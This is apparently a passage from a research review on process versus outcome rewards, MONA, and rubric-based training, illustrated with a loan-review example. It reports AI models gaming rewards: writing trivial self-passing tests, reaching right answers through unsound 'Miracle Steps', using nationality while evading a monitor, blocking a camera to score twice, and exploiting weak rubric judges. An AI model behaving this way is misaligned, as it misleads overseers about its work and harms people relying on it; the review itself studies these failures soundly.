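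They then retrained the reward model several times, each time replacing labels that differed sharply from the model's own scores. With ordinary Monte Carlo labels, the model's F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4. Correcting for recoveries raised it to 44.3, and the retraining raised it to 57.4. The same two changes raised best-of-8 accuracy from 71.5% to 74.7% and then to 75.9%.

The two tests agree here, which counts against dismissing best-of-N altogether. Cleaning up one kind of label can improve both scores, even though the tests may rank different kinds of labels in opposite orders. But best-of-N measures step quality only coarsely. The last 13 points gained on ProcessBench came with a gain of only 1.2 points on best-of-8, and the final model did no better than choosing the most common answer (75.8%). The model trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels did worse than taking a single answer without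 any reward model (72.7%).

### A step model trained without answers

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, removed both human step labels and final answers from the training of a reward model. They rely instead on what an ordinary language model already treats as plausible. They write a solution with a plus sign after each step that is supposed to be right and a minus sign after the first wrong one, then read off the probability the language model gives to each sign. If the first error is supposed to be at step j, the score is

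S(j) = log p⁻(j) + the sum of log p⁺(t) over all earlier steps t

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus. Suppose the language model gives a plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 after the three steps of a solution. Placing the first error at step 2 gives log(0.9 × 0.7), or log 0.63. The other possibilities, including no error at all, give at most log 0.162, so step 2 is the most plausible place for the mistake.

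Gadetsky and colleagues score several solutions together, so that the language model can use some as context for others, and train the reward model to choose the positions with the highest joint score. This raised the average F1 on ProcessBench to about 48, from about 37 when the same language model judged each solution separately. The result falls between Zhang and colleagues' results for Monte Carlo labels and for human labels, although the underlying models differ too much for a close comparison. Gadetsky and colleagues rule out only step labels, and the language model may also have learned from final answers in its earlier training.

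On best-of-8, the reward model scored 60.1%, and nine reward models trained with labels scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. Gadetsky and colleagues take this as evidence that a reward model can be useful without being very good at locating errors. That's fair if useful means producing right answers. But two of the nine, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (60.4%) and the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built from agreed labels (60.6%), are 42 points apart on ProcessBench. A best-of-8 score is therefore weak evidence of whether a new reward model recognises sound reasoning.

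Gadetsky and colleagues also used their unsupervised reward model in reinforcement learning. A small mathematics model trained on its scores averaged about 47% on three sets of problems, compared with about 43% when trained on whether its final answers were right. An otherwise identical reward model trained on human step labels was easier to exploit, and training a larger model with it collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. Another model learned to exploit the unsupervised version too. The researchers measured the gains in final answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reasoning also improved.

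### Miracle Steps

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies how models reach right answers by bad reasoning. The researchers read solutions from a small model trained only on final answers and sorted the faults into six types. In one type, an invalid method happens to give the right answer, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In another, the model makes an unproved assumption that happens to be true, such as assuming that the largest possible triangle is equilateral in a problem where it is.

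They named the strangest type Miracle Steps. In one solution, the model has to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tries two pairs that don't work, then writes down the correct pair without deriving it. It checks this pair for n = 1 and presents the problem as solved.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had access to the answer. They made it answer without any working and checked whether its 64 most likely answers included the correct one. They did for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed solution. Some of the problems came from a competition where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The researchers think memorised answers are a likely cause, but they describe the link as a correlation. A reward for the final answer reinforces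 a remembered answer as strongly as a derived one.

The model produced at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts for about 58% of problems from a 2024 competition. When Mang and colleagues also required sound reasoning, the figure fell to 26.7%.

Mang and colleagues then replaced the reward with a rubric score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, and a small reward model learned to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. Final answers played a minor part, because the team dropped problems where Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference. After training on the rubric scores, the model reached a right answer with sound reasoning on 62.6% of the competition problems. Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the model was writing out more of its working.

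Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples used to train the reward model, and judged whether the final reasoning was sound, so some of the improvement could reflect Gemini's biases. Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement and no bias towards the rubric-trained model. The share of problems with any right answer, a measure that doesn't depend on Gemini's assessment of the reasoning, also rose from about 58% to 84%. It is less clear how much the rubrics contributed, because the researchers did not test Gemini as a direct scorer without them.

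Stronger models also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems on which every right answer they had checked from the small model rested on unsound reasoning. They then found flawed reasoning behind right answers to these problems from leading models of 2025, including 4 of 29 from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from OpenAI's smaller o4-mini. These rates are not typical, because the problems were deliberately difficult.

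### Right verdicts with invalid reasons

Nearly all of these experiments are in mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026), which applies process supervision to models that search for documents as they reason, notes that research on process reward models still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action by an AI agent is correct, so developers estimate this from how the task ends. Outcomes therefore tend to have more influence where people are less able to check them against the steps.

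Final answers are also a better check on reasoning in mathematics because there are many possible wrong answers, so a wrong argument is less likely to reach the right one by chance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a task with only two possible answers in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. A reward model reads two responses to a request, writes a critique of them and chooses the better one. Developers commonly train these models on whether the choice matches a person's. In one example, the model correctly prefers the first of two accounts of the French Revolution. Its critique praises the structure and says that both accounts are factually correct, but the human reviewer preferred the first because the second contained historical errors.

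When the verdict was right, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model built for this kind of judging. On a standard set of mathematics problems, right verdicts very rarely came with flawed critiques. Guessing could account for much of the difference. If a model can judge 59% of the pairs correctly and guesses at random on the rest, it will be right 79% of the time, and 26% of its right verdicts will be lucky guesses.

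In this study, another language model judged a critique flawed if it didn't match the main points of a human reviewer's critique. A critique that made a good point the reviewer had missed would count as flawed, so the true rates of flawed critiques may be lower. Wang and colleagues checked the method on 49 hand-labelled examples and found it was right about 92% of the time.

A loan decision also has only two possible answers. If the bank labels half-written reviews by whether the model goes on to make the right decision, or tests its rubric by counting right decisions, luck will account for many of the successes. A bank relying on the evidence from mathematics would underestimate how many successes are due to luck.

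Wang and colleagues kept the outcome in their training but gave it a narrower role. The model gets a reward of 1 for a right verdict, plus a bonus if its critique matches the human reviewer's, and no reward for a wrong verdict. Models trained this way chose the better response more often than models trained on verdicts alone. Withholding all reward after a wrong verdict did little harm, because a wrong verdict almost always came with a flawed critique. The bank couldn't safely apply the same rule with repayment as the outcome, because a borrower the model was right to approve can still fall ill and default.

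## Rewards that depend on consequences, and rules fixed beforehand

Standards learned from results can miss bad reasoning, and they can also change what a model gains by influencing the results. Rewarding a bank's model when borrowers repay gives it an incentive to frighten them into paying. Having a loan officer score the model's advice before anyone acts on it removes that incentive. Farquhar and colleagues built a training method around this difference, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

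Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps. MONA does not address single-step reward hacking, where one bad action earns a high reward on its own. They accept this because overseers can usually check a single action more easily than a long plan, and because a single action can do less damage.

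### Looking one step ahead

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes a model to choose the action a₁ in situation s₁ that maximises the expected value of

r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action can therefore be worth taking purely for what it makes possible later. The myopic objective keeps only the first term, r(s₁, a₁), so a model trained on it has no reason to learn to do groundwork. MONA puts the foresight back by adding an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be:

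r(s₁, a₁) + approval(s₁, a₁)

This opinion is the foresight approval. Suppose the bank's model can ask a borrower for missing payslips before it decides. Ordinary training would reward the request if a better decision followed. Myopic training without approval would give it no reward, because asking earns nothing in itself. Under MONA, a loan officer who expects the payslips to help might give the request a reward of 0.5, which stays the same even if the payslips turn out to be useless.

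The officer can ask the model to explain itself, or commission weeks of research before answering. For models that operate a computer, Shah, one of MONA's designers, recommends letting the overseer see the immediate result of an action, such as which page a click opened. But approval must not depend on how the action eventually turned out. This rule excludes Math-Shepherd's labels, which Farquhar and colleagues cite as an example, and many newer methods. *TRCA* (2026) describes two common ways to score an agent's steps automatically. One is to use Monte Carlo labels, and the other is to judge early steps after seeing the completed attempt.

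Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the incentives that remain. A model has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. To find these incentives, draw an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. The incentive exists if the arrows lead from the model's action, through the thing in question, to a reward that counts in the objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning they run like this:

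action → immediate situation → next situation → … → later reward

The model therefore has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. Under MONA, later rewards don't count when training adjusts the present action, so the model has an incentive to control only the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval.

The last of these means that a model can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer. The theorem also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A step that looks good without any deception may set up a reward hack by chance, and a model may pursue goals it picked up elsewhere in its training. Farquhar and colleagues think stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than training that searches for one.

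### The same rewards, with and without later credit

In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave two models identical rewards. The models' training differed only in whether rewards from later steps counted towards earlier steps.

In the first experiment, a model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote a solution. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The solution's score was mainly the share of the first model's tests that the solution passed, with a small penalty for length. During ordinary training, the model answered a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then writing a program that returned the list unchanged.

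Each of those tests was valid and correct, so the model had earned its score for the first step. But training also credited the first step with making the second one easy. The MONA model earned a lower total reward but did better on held-out, high-quality tests, and its program actually sorted the list. The result held across ten runs of each method. However, the researchers had told the model to act like a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they think this affected what it tried.

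The second experiment used invented loan applications. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the correct decision in 70% of cases and nationality indicated it in every case. The model first wrote a summary that was supposed to leave nationality out, and a monitor penalised any reference to it. The model then accepted or rejected the application using only its summary, scoring +1 for a correct decision and −1 for an incorrect one. Without nationality, the best possible average score was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

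The ordinary model scored close to 1 and hardly ever triggered the monitor. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, its score fell sharply, so nationality was influencing its decisions. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded references to nationality. The ordinary model behaved much as before. The monitor's score evidently had little effect on that model, which suggests that the two models differed because of where the reward for the final decision went.

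These experiments also count against using the term "process supervision" broadly. The ordinary models received a separate score for their first step, as in the work of Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues, but still learned multi-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues argue that combining step scores with ordinary training encourages a process that looks good and achieves a high outcome reward. Shah describes stopping the flow of reward to earlier steps as "semi-orthogonal" to the choice between process and outcome feedback, so a developer could use either kind of feedback with or without it.

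### Approval from a frozen model

Human approval is expensive, so a developer might let a frozen model finish the task and use the result in place of that approval. This is close to a Monte Carlo label with a single completion. It has some appeal as a safety measure because the model in training can no longer set up its own later actions.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. They still trained the model on one step at a time, but the approval for each summary was now the score a frozen model received when it used that summary to make a decision. Loan decisions again depended on nationality. A summary scored higher if it led the frozen model to the "correct" decision, and including information about nationality was the most reliable way to do that.

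This is consistent with the theorem. The frozen model's decision is part of the approval, and the summary affects that decision, so there is again a causal path from the action through its consequences to a reward that counts. Shortening the model's horizon achieved little once the approval brought those consequences back into the reward.

Farquhar and colleagues set out a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

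| Step | Source of approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan |
| 2 | The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the model carries on | The model can gain by impressing the overseer |
| 3 | A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | Traders may foresee a high reward without noticing that it comes from a hack |
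| 4 | The overseer finishes the task, in a simulation or for real, and uses the result | The action may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| 5 | The model finishes the task in a simulation | Most of the benefit goes, though the model can't exploit anything the simulation lacks |
| 6 | The whole task plays out for real and the overseer copies the usual calculation | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

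They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. The frozen model belongs with the fourth. The order rests mostly on argument, since they demonstrated only that failure on the list.

### A small test of learned approval

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test the range in a small grid world from the original paper. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both, earning the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues had found that agents with a longer planning horizon hacked more often, and that agents with noisier approval needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

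Heath first checked the original result using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. Ordinary training produced reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA with perfect approval produced no hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases. This check confirms what the released data contain, but it doesn't independently repeat the training runs.

Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned version. Two classifiers, trained on samples from past attempts, estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

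Heath doesn't treat this as proof that learned approval is safe. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. At the limit of 50 steps per game, 1,536 steps is about 31 games. The agent rarely got one box into the hole, so it had little opportunity to get two in. With more training, it might have learned the task or the hack. Most of the results also come from a single run on a four-by-four grid.

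The learned approval is still the closest match in these experiments to the bank's rubric, because Heath fitted it to past attempts and then applied it to new ones. The bank is worse off in one respect, because repayment records don't mark which loans only looked good, whereas Heath's classifiers learned from examples that marked which attempts were hacks. Labels based on the reward alone would have made the double score look like the best result available.

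### A rubric chosen on old loans

A rubric that a bank chooses using past outcomes and then freezes doesn't appear among the six steps. Results can affect a reward in two ways that are easy to run together:

- **Case by case:** the reward for an action depends on what followed from that action.
- **At the level of the rule:** the reward depends only on the action, but someone chose the scoring rule by looking at what followed from earlier actions.

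Loan outcomes influenced the bank's rubric only before it was frozen. The borrowers in the old reviews have already repaid or defaulted, and the model can't change that. If it persuades a new borrower to take a second loan to keep up the payments, the resulting repayments don't raise its score, because the later consequences of its actions no longer affect its reward.

Freezing the rubric gives the bank the theorem's protection within an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), as long as training also stops later rewards from counting towards earlier steps. In the programming experiment, the researchers had fixed the rules for scoring tests and code in advance, but ordinary training still taught the model to use its first step to make the second one easy. A bank that scores a single page of reasons once has only one step to protect. If its model first chooses which documents to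 request and then writes the review, the bank has to keep the review's score from counting towards the request.

The theorem doesn't cover what the rule rewards in the first place. Suppose the bank validates two candidate items on the invented loan data. "The applicant's income exceeds their expenses" agrees with the outcome 70% of the time, and "The applicant has the favoured nationality" agrees 100% of the time. The second item scores better, and if the bank fits weights to the data, the income item gets no weight because it adds nothing to a perfect predictor.

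A bank would presumably remove an item that named a nationality, but it might not recognise a stand-in for one. Since nationality matches the outcome perfectly in these data, an item that matches nationality 85% of the time also matches the outcome 85% of the time. Any stand-in that matches nationality more than 70% of the time predicts the outcome better than cash flow does. OpenAI mentions a well-known similar case in medicine, in which a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray.

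Keeping both items wouldn't help much. If the stand-in and cash flow make unrelated errors, the best weights are the logarithms of their odds of being right:

- stand-in: log(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73
- cash flow: log(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85

The two items would disagree on 36% of applications, and the stand-in would determine the decision each time. Decisions made this way would score 0.70 on the experiment's scale, compared with 0.40 for cash flow alone, so the bank would see an improvement. The model would have learned to treat people differently by nationality because the rubric rewarded it. It would have had no incentive to influence any borrower's repayments.

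In the invented applications, the other fields were unrelated to nationality, so a stand-in for nationality could only have come from reviews written by someone who had seen the applicant's nationality. Real applications contain addresses, employers and schools, so many more stand-ins could pass validation.

A rule can also predict outcomes so well that fixing it beforehand makes little difference. Math-Shepherd's finished scorer is a rule of this general type, since it scores new steps without completing the solution. Suppose the bank trained a similar scorer on a million summaries, each labelled with the score the frozen decision-maker earned using it. If accurate enough, the scorer would give a new summary almost the same score as the frozen decision-maker would have earned, and would reward the same use of nationality. The model being trained would then learn from nearly the same rewards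 as in the experiment that failed, even though no new decisions were used to compute them.

Farquhar and colleagues' ban on step rewards derived from outcomes is therefore broader than their theorem requires, and this is a good reason to make it broader. Twelve readable items are too crude to forecast individual decisions that closely.

### Training, revalidating and training again

The bank probably won't leave its rubric alone for ever. Lending conditions change, and some of the twelve items will stop agreeing with repayment. Suppose it revalidates the rubric using loans that its own model has reviewed:

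1. The bank validates its first rubric on old loans, none of which had a payment holiday. It keeps an item that rewards payments the borrower can easily meet in the first year.
2. Training on this rubric leads the model to propose some loans with no payments due until month thirteen.
3. A year later, the bank revalidates. Those loans have perfect first-year records, so a new candidate item, "the review suits the start of repayment to the borrower", agrees strongly with the outcome.
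4. The bank adds the item, and the next round of training rewards payment holidays directly.

The model's proposals affected repayments, repayments affected the rubric, and the rubric now sets the reward. The model's actions therefore affect its rewards through their consequences again, with the bank's staff as one link in the causal chain. The first validation couldn't have selected this trick because no old loan contained it, but the second validation selected it after the model introduced it.

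Part of the protection survives if each round trains only on its own rubric. Rewards from the second round then don't affect how training adjusts behaviour in the first, so training doesn't teach the model to propose payment holidays in order to change the rubric. But the procedure as a whole still reinforces whatever raised measured repayments, much as ordinary reinforcement learning would, but more slowly. A developer who let rewards from later rounds count towards earlier behaviour would lose this remaining protection too.

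Repeating selection also makes it stronger. In the earlier example, choosing once from 1,024 rubrics raised the sound and contaminated parts of a rubric's agreement with repayment by about 2.3 standard deviations each. Suppose instead that the bank starts from an average rubric, and each round it writes ten variants of the current rubric and keeps the best. If the variants differ from one another only a third as much as the original rubrics did, each round raises the contaminated part by about 0.36 of the original standard deviation. After seven rounds, and only 70 rubrics examined, the total is 2.5, which is more than the single choice produced. After twenty rounds it is 7.3, if the writers can keep producing variants that differ this much.

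Some machine-learning methods shorten the gap between rounds until the loop is nearly continuous. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) alternates between updating a step scorer and updating the agent it scores. The paper describes this as "a self-reinforcing training loop" and reports better performance and more stable training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists ARCO, a method in which step-by-step rubrics change together with the agent. SERA freezes each list of criteria before an attempt but keeps training the list-writer on verified successes.

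Readers of the MONA post discussed an extreme version of this loop. One proposed that a trusted, weaker model should judge a stronger model's advice and learn which advice works. Someone warned in reply that if developers train the weaker model to succeed at the task, it will learn to accept whatever the stronger model suggests and stop constraining it. The proposer answered that a little training might be safe if the weaker model stayed close to human judgement. Another reader thought this would leave it somewhere between its original values and the pursuit of reward, with no guarantee of where. The same uncertainty applies to a rubric that the bank revises a little every quarter.

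The bank could revalidate only on loans that its model had never influenced, such as a random share that officers still handle alone. New tricks from the model then couldn't affect the evidence. Repeated selection would still favour contaminated items, and the officers' loans might become a poor guide to the model's loans. But this would keep more of MONA's protection than revalidating on all loans.

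### Byrnes's doubts, and the price of foresight

The version of process-based supervision that Byrnes had reconstructed from Karnofsky was a predecessor of MONA. When the MONA post appeared, Byrnes commented that the two ideas looked very similar or identical, and asked why the paper treated them as different. One of MONA's designers agreed that they were the same idea, probably inherited from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The paper was contrasting MONA with step-level rewards in the style of Uesato and Lightman, which developers often combine with ordinary training. Byrnes later added "MONA" to the title of the older post. The disagreement was mostly about the name, but the name matters here because a developer can do process supervision in the sense of Lightman and colleagues without getting any of MONA's protection.

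Byrnes has deeper doubts about the idea. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes imagines an AI that alternates between thinking out of sight and printing its next step. The printouts look like a process, but each one is also the outcome of unseen thinking. Byrnes writes that calling this "process-based" is "almost a shell game". The same complaint applies to the bank's page of reasons, since a model can write good reasons for a decision it reached in some other way.

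Byrnes grants that the method solves a narrow problem. Under ordinary training, an AI might gain a little unauthorised influence over the world, do better at its task because of it, and receive a reward that nobody realises is reinforcing the behaviour. If overseers judge each proposal before anyone carries it out, training can't reinforce that success. But an AI needs expectations about the future to predict what an overseer will approve, and Byrnes thinks it may develop preferences about the future as well. As long as those preferences help it propose steps that overseers like, training will preserve them.

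Byrnes's stronger objection is that MONA may limit what an AI can do. A MONA-trained AI is rewarded for how good its next step looks, not for whether its project succeeds. In Byrnes's example, an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier how it heat-treats its bolts. An overseer would need to know the project extremely well to recognise that this question, out of a thousand similar ones, is worth asking. Similarly, an AI may say that it needs to buy a document because it is unsure about a safety rule, and the overseer can't tell whether it is really unsure. Byrnes suspects that advanced AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant.

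Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA may reduce performance, and don't recommend it for current systems. They also prove that if approval matches the future reward an expert would earn, a perfectly trained MONA model will do at least as well as that expert. Byrnes doubts that overseers could provide such approval without redoing much of the project. This argument assumes a future AI that learns somewhat as a human brain does, and Byrnes says that people with other assumptions may reasonably disagree.

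In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes again rejects MONA, mainly because it sacrifices capability. Byrnes notes that today's training from human feedback resembles MONA, and that training on answers a program can check has so far resembled it in some ways, but warns that the latter may change as researchers trade safety for capability. One commenter replied that rewards cover only a limited period, currently a short one, so training shouldn't encourage schemes that take longer to succeed. Another expected that period to grow to a year or even ten. A bank that revalidates its rubric every year already lets behaviour influence rewards over a similar period.

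The best reason to revalidate is that otherwise the overseers never learn from results. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move, now known as Move 37, that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer approving moves in advance would probably have marked it down. After the game, players understood why it was brilliant, and an overseer who had studied it could approve similar moves in future. The bank could likewise add an item to its rubric only when a loan officer can explain why it should lead to better lending. An officer who asked why the payment-holiday loans had perfect first-year records would quickly find the answer, but might miss a subtler trick.

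## What goes wrong when no outcome checks the standards

A loan officer who never hears how the loans turned out can keep rewarding reviews that only look thorough. Suppose a bank trains a model to review loan applications, using a rubric based on its officers' arguments and never compared with repayments. One item gives credit for naming the weakest point in the application. During training, the model learns that almost any weakness will earn this credit, so it mentions that the applicant has moved house twice and leaves out an undeclared second mortgage. The language model that applies the rubric still gives the review credit, which raises its score. If the bank had looked at repayments, it might have noticed that reviews meeting this item were no longer associated with better loans.

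The main reason to validate rubrics against outcomes is that a standard for reasoning starts as somebody's opinion of what good reasoning looks like, and models learn shortcuts that satisfy that opinion during training. In 2026, several groups trained models on rubrics that had not been validated against outcomes and measured the effects.

### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained a small language model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One language model scored the answers during training. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then scored the same answers on the same rubric items, but their scores weren't used in training. Because the rubric was the same, any gap between the two scores came from the judging.

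The researchers did this once with a weak training judge, which agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of items, and once with a strong one, which agreed on 92%. At regular intervals, they calculated what share, by weight, of the items the model had just started to get credit for were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, the panel considered most of the model's new credit undeserved. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise over time.

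The 53,447 wrong credits fall into three groups of roughly equal size. In the first, an item required several things and the answer contained only some of them. In the second, the judge credited a claim that the answer never made. In the third, the judge accepted a related claim in place of the right one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A better judge would help a lot, but it would probably still make the same kinds of mistake.

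### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

The researchers then compared the original model with the medical model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher in completeness, but 0.85 lower in factual correctness, 1.10 lower in relevance and 2.91 lower in conciseness.

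One likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only about 9% went to items that penalised unwanted content or checked whether claims were true. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. This explanation rests on correlations, because the researchers didn't retrain the model on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each version of the training only once.

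A second rubric doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The same medical model kept improving on HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. But HealthBench also gives about three quarters of its weight to items that reward answers for including something, so it can miss the same fault.

### Higher scores and worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a larger failure in medical advice. It scored each model on two sets of HealthBench items. "Coverage" measured how well answers met detailed items written for each case, similar to those used in training. "Appropriateness" used items that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and answers became four times as long.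 In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician-agreed items for that case.

Length alone doesn't explain this, because cutting the answers by 42% barely changed their appropriateness. The researchers mostly blame adding up rubric items. A correct decision about whether a patient needs urgent care may earn no more points than a reminder to drink water, and the reminder is much easier to write. They showed this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The bank could run the same test on its own rubric in an afternoon, without waiting for any repayments.

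As a remedy, they group the items and give credit for a group only if all its items hold. Suppose a rubric has ten equal items, three of them in one group. If the items are scored separately, meeting one of the three always earns 0.1. If they are grouped, meeting it earns 0.3 when the other two also hold and nothing otherwise. If the model meets the other two with independent probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, reliably meeting the third earns 0.03 on average. If those probabilities are 0.9 each, it earns about 0.24. The model therefore gains most by finishing a group it has nearly completed.

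The full method also cancels each group's credit if the answer meets a specified condition, such as delaying urgent care. It raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, both better than with ordinary rubric training, but appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers point out that the untrained model did well partly by giving cautious answers that met few of the detailed items.

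### Making a rubric harder to game

A fixed rubric gives the model the same target at every step of training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how long that target stays useful. A cheap judge scored the model during training, and every 20 steps a stronger judge, costing twenty times as much, graded it on separate questions. On medical questions, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2% while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%, widening the gap from 29 points to 44. A judge that was too strict by a constant amount couldn't produce this pattern, but one whose errors changed with the model's style could.

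Yang and colleagues then removed a random 30% to 50% of the items from the reward at each step, dropping the same items for all the answers they were comparing. A trick that satisfied one item therefore earned a reward only some of the time. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's score by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the ordinary eight-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak, and the best dropout version fell 16.4. A developer would have done better to stop ordinary training at its peak of 67.5% than to continue with dropout, which averaged 57.4% late in training. But with only the training score, the developer wouldn't have known when to stop.

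*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a signal that takes fewer resources to measure. The researchers had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

Developers can also repair a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes bad answers that meet every item, another confirms they are bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch them. One of the original rubrics gave full marks to an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77% of the time, compared with 74% for the best competing method.

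### Judges checking other judges

In the experiments that tracked what training did to medical and science answers, the main evidence of harm came from stronger models' judgments or from a model applying expert rubric items. Nobody followed patients to see whether they reached hospital in time. If the training judge and the stronger judge both favor confident language, a model that learns to sound confident will score higher with both. *Rubric Armor* instead tested its rubrics on pairs of answers with the better one already marked, including some in mathematics and coding.

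*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that strong judges can disagree about whether rubric training improved a model's answers. Two leading models compared the answers of the trained and untrained science models without using a rubric. One preferred the untrained model in about 1% of comparisons, and the other preferred it in about 90%. They agreed more in medicine, where both usually preferred the untrained model, and in writing and dialogue, where both usually preferred the trained one. So rubric training without outcome checks doesn't always make answers worse, and when strong judges disagree this much, it is hard to know whether it has.

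These studies are good evidence that a rubric needs some check from outside the training loop, but weaker evidence that the check should be an outcome. The physicians' items exposed the bad medical advice, and those items are opinions about what good advice contains.

### Letting final answers overrule step scores

Mathematics allows a more direct comparison, because a program can check the answers. Developers commonly have a model attempt each problem several times and reward the attempts that do better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the final answers. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time.

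*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) fills this gap with step scores from one of the process reward models that Zhang and colleagues released. The method uses only the final answers when some attempts are right and others wrong, and switches to step scores when all are wrong. It adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps, then compares the total with the group average. For example, steps that score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 in one solution have totals of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1 before that comparison.

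The table gives the average accuracy on six sets of problems for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Reward | 1.5 billion (%) | 7 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Step scores only, multiplied together | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| Multiplied step scores, used only when every attempt fails | 26.7 | not reported |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

When trained on step scores alone, the smaller model reached 31% accuracy on grade-school problems, compared with 71% when trained on final answers. The larger model lost only about a point on average, so training on step scores alone doesn't always cause a large drop. For the smaller model, most of the recovery came from limiting when step scores count, and the rest of the method added about one point. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% and 12% over final answers alone, which correspond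 to 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points.

VeriGate protects the model from errors in the step scores, but it accepts the errors that come from judging solutions by their final answers. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, a solution that reaches the right answer by a Miracle Step earns the full reward, while a sound solution with a slip at the end earns none. If the bank used the same rule, it would go by repayment instead of its officers' judgment whenever some loans in a group were repaid and others weren't.

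### How much a total can teach about its parts

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, under certain conditions, having only one result for many steps is less of a limitation than it seems. They compare data on past attempts that records the true reward for every step with data that records only the total. When only totals are available, their method finds step rewards that add up to the totals as closely as possible, then trains on them as if they were the true step rewards.

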